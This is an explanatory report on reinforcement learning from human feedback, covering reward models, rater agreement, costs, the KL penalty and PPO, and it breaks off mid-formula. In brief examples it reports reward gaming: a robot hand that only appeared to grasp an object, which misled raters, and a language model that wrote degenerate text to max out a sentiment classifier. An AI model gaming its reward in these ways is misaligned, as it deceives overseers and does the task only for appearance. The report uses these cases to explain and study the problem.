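# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it works, where it fails, and the move to rubrics, verifiers and environments

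## What human feedback was meant to solve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In its usual form, people read two answers that a language model has written to the same question and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, and in early 2023 RLHF drew most of the interest in how to train language models further after their initial training on web text. Since late 2024, other ways of scoring answers have taken over much of that work, which raises the question of whether they have superseded RLHF.

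### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well follow it with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is a likely piece of text. When Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which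 the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of both his terms and stopped.

All such further training is called post-training, and its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers and continue the next-token training on them, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. This reliably turns a model that continues text into one that replies. But each example contains only an answer to copy, with no worse answer for comparison. The training also measures error token by token, so it can penalize a harmless synonym about as much as an invented fact. Imitating people is also not quite the goal, because a model that lacks the knowledge a person would draw on may write something that only sounds knowledgeable.

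Reinforcement learning uses a reward, which someone has to define, instead of examples to copy. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat repeatedly reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off, following a rule called its policy. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random, and the temperature swings widely. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely, and over many trials the thermostat learns a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

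With a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The action is writing an answer. The standard set-up is simpler than the thermostat's in one respect, because it ends after a single answer. That answer has no effect on which prompt comes next, and it gets one reward, however long it is. The policy also starts out much better than random switching, because pretraining and fine-tuning have already made it fluent, which leaves the reward as the difficult part.

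### Easy to judge, hard to specify

The thermostat's reward can be written in one line. Suppose the task is instead to explain opportunity cost to someone who has never studied economics. A good explanation is accurate and clear, and covers enough without being too long. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a text on those qualities.

Researchers used formulas to score a model's output where they had them. Summaries were usually scored with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) called ROUGE a rough proxy for what people care about. A summary can reuse most of the right words and still get the story wrong. The problem gets worse when a model is trained to raise its score on the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano,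 Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designers could write a simple reward, based on its sensors, that roughly captures a clean table, but the robot will often learn behaviour that scores well and still leaves them dissatisfied.

Demonstrations help only with tasks that people can do themselves. Few people could steer a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape through a somersault, but most can watch two attempts and say which looked more like one. RLHF relies on this ability to judge behavior that is hard to specify. Raters compare two attempts at the same task and choose the one they prefer, and a model learns a reward function from their choices.

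Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because they found people's comparisons far more consistent. They also tested both kinds of feedback with simulated raters, which removed human inconsistency as a factor. On robot-control tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much from task to task. On video games, where they had reduced the scores to little more than positive or negative, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

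### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Learning from human ratings was already an old idea in 2017, but cost had limited its use. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of practice, and no one can pay a person to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, had people judge under 1% of what the system did. They used those judgements to fit a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like any piece of behaviour. The reward model then scored everything else. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. For one Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and labelling about $36 at the US minimum wage.

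They tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true score from the system and using it only to check the results. On the robot tasks, the system came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score after 700 human comparisons. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned a good deal on most of the Atari games, but it never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own points, since raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, even when it earned no points.

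In the demonstration that people remember, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the resulting flip as a good deal less elegant. The test was informal, because the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the outcome, but it shows the method's appeal. DeepMind (2017) also reported that people with no technical experience could teach the system a goal, in some cases with half an hour of feedback.

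The same OpenAI announcement describes an early failure of this approach. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. OpenAI then drew thick lines into the scene to help raters judge depth, but training still rewarded whatever the raters approved of. The gap between approval and actual quality is small for backflips but wider for work such as a legal memo, whose errors take an afternoon to find.

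The first work applying the method to language models appeared in 2019, and Lambert credits it with settling much of the vocabulary that the field still uses. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary of their own. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) wrote better summaries after training on human comparisons than a model with 12 billion that had only imitated human summaries. Raters also preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own. Part of the preference for the models' summaries came from their length, because raters liked longer summaries and the models wrote them. When the researchers corrected for this, the share of cases in which raters preferred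 a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary to the poster's fell from 70% to 65%. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had seen news only in pretraining and all the fine-tuning and human comparisons used Reddit posts. This suggests that they had learned something more general than how to summarize Reddit posts.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) went beyond summaries, which are one narrow kind of text, and trained a model to answer whatever people ask. The model, InstructGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained largely on requests from OpenAI's own customers. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model larger does not by itself make it better at following instructions.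 Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had used its alignment research, which aims to make models do what their users and makers intend, in a product.

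ChatGPT followed later that year. OpenAI (2022) trained it by the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes in data collection, and gave it a conversational format. In the launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and gave as one reason that during reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth". The reward came from a prediction of what raters would like, and raters can like wrong answers.

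### The recipe and what came after it

These projects arrived at a procedure with three steps. First, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers use these answers for supervised fine-tuning of a language model. Second, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of many prompts, raters say which they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, called preference data. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that this training started from. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and repeat the last two steps. In this report, RLHF means the second and third steps.

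Three other sources of reward have since joined the reward model:

- A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right, for instance by checking that the sum of the primes below 20 comes out as 77, or by running a set of tests on a piece of software.
- A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for a good answer, usually specific to one prompt, which another language model, the judge, applies to what the policy wrote.
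- An environment is a simulated workplace with tools, a task and a way of scoring the result, in which the model acts over many steps before it earns anything.

Verifiers provide the source of truth that OpenAI lacked in 2022, at least for questions with checkable answers. Developers use rubrics and environments to score work that a simple check can't.

### Three meanings of "superseded"

Whether all this has superseded RLHF depends on what one takes to have gone, and there are at least three candidates.

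If human comparisons define RLHF, then it is over when people no longer read pairs of answers and choose between them, even if the rest of the recipe stays the same. Lambert reports that many new projects have a language model choose instead, or use an existing reward model, because collecting human preference data is slow and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The balance between human and machine preferences in training the leading models is not public.

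A scalar reward model, which reduces an answer to one number, can be removed while the human comparisons remain. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. A reward model can also learn from comparisons that no human made. So when the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the scalar reward model from DeepSeek-V4 in 2026, that change alone did not show how much human judgement still went into the model.

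The claim could instead mean that developers still train on preferences, but that this has become a small part of what they do. Lambert's position is close to this. He describes RLHF as now just one piece of post-training and says the main innovation has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the reward. Yet he also says reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and get their abilities largely from RLVR, still use large amounts of RLHF. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the open model that made RLVR famous in early 2025, combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

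The answer also depends on whether we count examples or computing time. Tülu 3, the 2024 project that gave RLVR its name, used about a million preference pairs but only about ten thousand prompts with verifiable answers. Measured by computing time, however, training has since shifted strongly towards reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A small share of computing does not imply a small effect. All of InstructGPT's fine-tuning, including human feedback, used less than 2% of the computing and data used to pretrain GPT-3.

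## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

A reward model learns only from the comparisons its developers collect, so they start by deciding what people will compare. InstructGPT is a good example to follow from the first prompt to the finished reward model, because OpenAI published most of the details.

### Prompts and answers

When Ouyang and colleagues began, customers rarely sent the ordinary GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions, so raters wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that customers had listed when applying for access. Once an early version of InstructGPT was online, customers sent it their own requests, which made up about four-fifths of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. They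 also put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so the model could not do well on the test by learning a particular customer's habits.

Writing prompts lets developers control the topics, while collecting them from users shows what people really ask. Existing language-processing datasets would have been a poor substitute for either. They consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, sampling by topic, complexity and language. About a fifth of its 40,476 comparisons concern programming, and another fifth are in languages other than English.

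Next, one or more models answer the prompts. Most of InstructGPT's answers came from models trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and some came from versions already trained by reinforcement learning. Answers from the model in training or a close relative are called on-policy. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, considers them the best material, because each model family writes in its own style and a reward model is more dependable on the kind of text it has seen. Wang and colleagues instead used 17 models and paired answers from two different ones. Variety also helps because developers learn little from raters' choices when all the answers are alike. A team training one policy has good reason to use its own model's answers, but a public dataset has to be useful for many policies.

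The rater records only which answer in a pair is better, so a model can learn from a choice between two wrong answers if one is less wrong.

### Raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. Selecting people who agree with the researchers makes the data more consistent, but the data then partly reflects the researchers' own preferences.

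OpenAI's instructions to raters asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and explained what to do when these aims conflicted. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one OpenAI used to grade the result. Ouyang and colleagues knew this, and left the difficult question of when a model should refuse a request to later work.

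A pool of 40 generalists is less suited to judging advanced physics or a long piece of code. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not consult a language model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters use language models, for instance to run code, as long as a person made the final decision. This lets raters check things they could not check alone, but it can also bring the models' own preferences into the data, which a ban prevents.

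Experts cost more than crowdworkers, and some projects use both. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a dataset called MultiPref in which each pair of responses was rated by two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. Having both groups rate the same pairs lets a developer measure what expertise adds before paying for more of it.

### What a rater records

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so raters produce many comparisons for the amount they read. But the pairs overlap, since each answer in a list of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same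 training step prevented the overfitting and required less computation.

Many later projects show raters two answers and ask how strongly they prefer one. The scale can include a tie, which lets raters accurately report that the answers are equally good, or omit it, which forces them to choose. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a six-level scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Raters can also reject both answers, and they explain their choice in a sentence or two. Before training, developers usually discard everything except which answer won. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that in 2022 Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

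Users can also provide feedback without being hired. A thumbs up or down is cheap and comes from someone who wanted the answer, but it rates a single answer, so it doesn't directly produce a comparison. Some training methods can use such votes as they are. Chatbots also sometimes show a user two answers and ask which they prefer. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT so similar that choosing between them would provide very little information. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on another free source, up-votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on its own raters' choices.

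### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A separate group that had taken no screening test and produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found about 73% agreement for summaries. Their researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. This suggests that some disagreement came from details that one person had missed, although discussion can also lead people to conform. Taking the majority choice of three raters modestly raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%, but required three times the labour.

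This disagreement between raters limits how well a reward model can predict an individual rater's choices. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of raters favour the same answer. Two raters picked at random then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a model that always predicts the majority choice is right 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same 73% agreement means that even the best model is right only 73% of the time. A reward model with 72% accuracy may therefore be close to the best possible.

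Newer datasets often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, using a version that counts large disagreements more heavily. But they collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart, which necessarily raises agreement. They give 0.878 for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered in the same way, whereas *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 comparisons and 0.268 for MultiPref. Anyone buying or judging preference data should ask for the figure before filtering, because filtering removes genuine differences of opinion along with careless mistakes.

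### What comparisons cost

Published prices for human comparisons are rough. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per comparison, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $2 to $5 without a source. Using specialists or several raters per pair would cost more. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer often has to throw away much of the early work while the two sides refine the instructions. Vendors also plan their workforce weeks ahead, so a team that isn't ready when its slot arrives may pay for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

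Language models can rate answers for far less money than people. Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent per comparison for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the prompts and answers. $100 would buy 76 human comparisons or nearly 10,000 machine-made ones. They spent equal budgets on each kind, trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and had a language model compare the results with reference answers. Most of the benefit from machine-made data came within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Human data on helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best machine-made result for two of the three models, while human data on summaries never caught up.

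These results strongly support using AI raters when the budget is small. They are weaker evidence on whether AI judgements are as good as human ones, because the two kinds of data also contained different prompts and answers. A 2024 model wrote the answers in the AI-rated data, while OpenAI's summaries date from 2020. An AI judge might also favour models trained on AI choices. In a test on 100 comparisons, the judge agreed with each of two researchers from the team about as often as they agreed with each other.

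Liu and colleagues combined human and machine labels. People carefully checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labelled a larger set after being shown similar human-checked examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and collected more pairs like those it got wrong for the next round of labelling. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then used reward models and language models to sort through tens of millions of public comparisons without further human help, and the final training set contained 26 million. This method directs human attention to the cases that the current reward model gets wrong. It also makes the term "human preference data" looser than it was in 2022, since people directly checked only a small part of the collection.

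### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores comes from a paper on paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives every answer a positive strength and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, the odds are three to one and raters choose A 75% of the time. Let *a* and *b* be the logarithms of the two strengths. These are the scores, and unlike strengths they can be negative. The chance that A wins is then

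P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*a*) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))) = σ(*a* − *b*),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. So the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores.

Fitting the model means finding scores under which the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. In practice, training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons:

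loss = −ln σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer).

The loss is small when the model gave the rater's choice a high probability, and grows when the choice was a surprise:

| Score gap, *a* − *b* | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
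| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each comparison also produces a gradient on the gap between the two scores, equal in size to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. When A scores 1.0 higher than B, a rater who chooses A widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27, and one who chooses B narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. If 73% of raters choose A, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1.0. For InstructGPT's ranked lists, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the same loss over all the pairs in a list.

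The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote is, not how much better the answer is. It keeps growing if every rater finds A very slightly clearer, but settles at about 1.1 if three-quarters find A far better and the rest disagree. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried to restore the missing information by having raters choose among four strengths of preference. The loss subtracted a margin from the gap, so a clearly better answer had to outscore the other by more. In the large-margin version, the margin ranged from 0 for a negligible preference to 3 for a significant one. The reward model became more accurate on clearly different answers, but its scores also moved towards two extremes.

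The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so adding a different number for each prompt doesn't change it either. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a poem that scores higher than an answer about tax isn't necessarily better. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores until answers written by its raters averaged 0. Multiplying the scores does change the loss. If the difference is 1.0, the model predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and doubling the difference raises that to 88%.

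The model also assumes that all answers lie on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. But Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that real preferences change over time, depend on how a choice is framed, and can run in a circle when the choice is complex. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal majorities, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score.

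### Building the reward model

Developers could solve directly for the scores of a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, so they need a model that computes a score from the text. They usually start with a language model because it can already process the prompt and the answer. Its last layer turns an internal summary of the text into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, read at the end of the answer, and train the model on comparisons with the loss above.

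OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, up to the largest at 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and took far more compute. OpenAI trained the smaller model for only one pass through the comparisons, because further passes quickly made it worse on new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still gives a single pass as the rule. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of its 18 best models had received one, so it is better to test the number of passes than to fix it in advance.

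### Testing it before training

The first test measures the reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out of training, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the rater's choice higher. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The reward model had learned little that was specific to individual raters, although OpenAI had screened all of them in the same way.

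Public benchmarks compare reward models from different developers. The first popular one, RewardBench, is no longer much use for comparing the best models, some of which score above 95%. Wang and colleagues point out that it also contained accidental clues. For example, correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems formatted the final answer differently. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve.

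RewardBench 2 is harder than the first RewardBench, and models typically score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, and covers six areas. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These areas are factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best model that Malik and colleagues list, one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averages 84.1% but scores 66.3% on precise instructions. It has 8 billion parameters and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and it scored higher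 than much larger language models acting as judges.

### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark also work better in use. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

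The results were different when 17 reward models were each used to train the same policy with reinforcement learning. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse ones. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy had, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Benchmark scores were useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing among decent ones. Among top models, higher scores may even go with worse policies, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and results after RLHF.

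Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts two answers in the right order, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If a reward model ranks all of a policy's likely answers correctly but gives them almost identical scores, the training signal for making one more probable than another is very weak. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance in the scores of a policy's own answers slows learning, however accurate the ranking is. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of that variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer.

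They tested this with a strong reward model standing in for human judgement, and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several weaker reward models. Another reward model, which ranked every pair correctly but had deliberately compressed scores, improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to make the point. They also found that accuracy matters more as training continues, because an inaccurate reward model eventually leads the policy in the wrong direction. The spread also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice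 for another.

Some mistakes also do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight errors more heavily when they are likely to harm training. These measures usually predict results after RLHF better than plain accuracy does, but the relationship can still be weak. *R-Align* (2026) gives a starker example, with two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. They had similar benchmark scores, and the reward rose steadily in training with either one, but only one policy kept improving. The other's performance on general questions, science, coding and instruction following collapsed.

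Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it is used to estimate the quality of the trained policy, which is itself judged by imperfect tests. A developer can estimate that quality better by measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers, checking how far apart those answers' scores are, and comparing candidate reward models in short training runs. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers choosing from a leaderboard repeat the top reward model's recipe on their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

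## Training the model against the reward

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the policy to write answers that score highly. They also penalise the policy for diverging from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to the answers that raters compared.

### What training maximises

For a given prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives it, and *r*(*y*) the reward model's score. The starting model is usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Training tries to maximise

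average of *r*(*y*) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the average runs over answers that the policy itself writes, and then over prompts. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π, π₀) = average of ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

It is 0 when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy produces more of the answers that the starting model rarely gave. β sets how much this difference reduces the reward. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. Making each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable makes the whole answer nearly 14,000 times more probable. At InstructGPT's setting of β = 0.02, that change reduces the answer's reward by 0.19 points.

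*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which first applied the method to language models, shows what happens without the penalty. One experiment trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. With no penalty, the model answered different passages with nearly the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output produced different gibberish with a similar score. The classifier had learned to sort real reviews, so its scores were meaningless for text that no reviewer would write.

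The penalty keeps the policy near text for which the score is meaningful, and it also preserves some variety in the answers. In this task, it was also part of the goal. When Ziegler and colleagues used human raters, they asked them to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

β has to be chosen by experiment. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters scored InstructGPT highest with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Those values do not transfer to another reward model, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a standard spread before training. Even then, two runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they set a target distance and adjusted β by up to 2% per step to reach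 it.

A uniform penalty also discourages useful changes. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting the penalty by the starting model's confidence, so that the policy can explore more on tokens where that confidence is low. This version performed better than the ordinary penalty in tests on addition, a much narrower task than answering users.

### The best possible policy

If the policy could give answers any probabilities at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

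π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange:

*r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β ln Z.

Now put the right-hand side into the objective in place of *r*(*y*). The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

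objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first part does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is 0 only when π and π\* are the same. So the objective reaches its maximum, β ln Z, exactly when the policy equals π\*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| | Reward | Starting probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
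|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Answer 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| KL divergence from start | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

With β = 1, the three starting probabilities become 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, or 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Their sum, Z, is 2.79, and dividing by it gives the fourth column. The best policy still gives the worst answer 18% of the time, because reducing that share further would raise the penalty more than the reward. A policy that always gave answer 3 would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61. That leaves 0.39, less than the 0.70 the model had before any training. With β = 0.25, the penalty for the same change is a quarter as large, and the best policy gives answer 3 in 97% of cases.

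The solution only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. An answer that starts a million times less likely than another needs a score 13.8 × β higher to become equally likely. With β = 0.02 that is only 0.28, so InstructGPT's penalty would in principle have allowed very large changes. The length of training therefore matters as well as β. In their simplest task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. Their policy was still well short of it after two million training samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

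Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the solution unchanged, because it multiplies each response's weight and Z by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores therefore does not affect the solution.

Developers cannot compute π\* directly for a real prompt, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Even if they knew Z, they would still need a language model that produces the probabilities π\* assigns, so they train one to approximate them.

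### One PPO update

The policy writes an answer by choosing discrete tokens, so ordinary differentiation cannot show how a small change in its parameters would alter the score. Reinforcement learning uses sampled answers instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that each update combines the direction that would make a sampled token more probable with a number for how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative.

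InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). For language models, PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for computing the penalty, and a value model that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. InstructGPT's value model had 6 billion parameters and began as a copy of the reward model. One update went as follows.

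1. The policy wrote an answer to each of 512 prompts, and the system recorded the probability it had given to every token.
2. The reward model gave each finished answer one score. The system also charged every token β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model.
3. The system estimated each token's advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the value model had expected at that point.
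4. It split the answers into eight groups of 64 and adjusted the policy on each group in turn, using a clipped objective that limits how much any token can gain from one batch. It also trained the value model to predict more accurately.
5. It discarded the answers and began again with new ones from the updated policy.

InstructGPT's training repeated this about 500 times, producing 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts. These prompts needed no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers.

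As an example of steps 3 and 4, suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. The final score minus the penalties from that token onwards is 1.0, and the value model predicted 0.7. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the difference, 0.3. PPO implementations usually blend this with estimates that cover only the next few tokens and rely on the value model for the rest. These shorter-range estimates vary less from sample to sample but inherit the value model's mistakes.

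During the update, let the ratio be the token's current probability divided by the 0.10 it had when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and clipped ratio × advantage,

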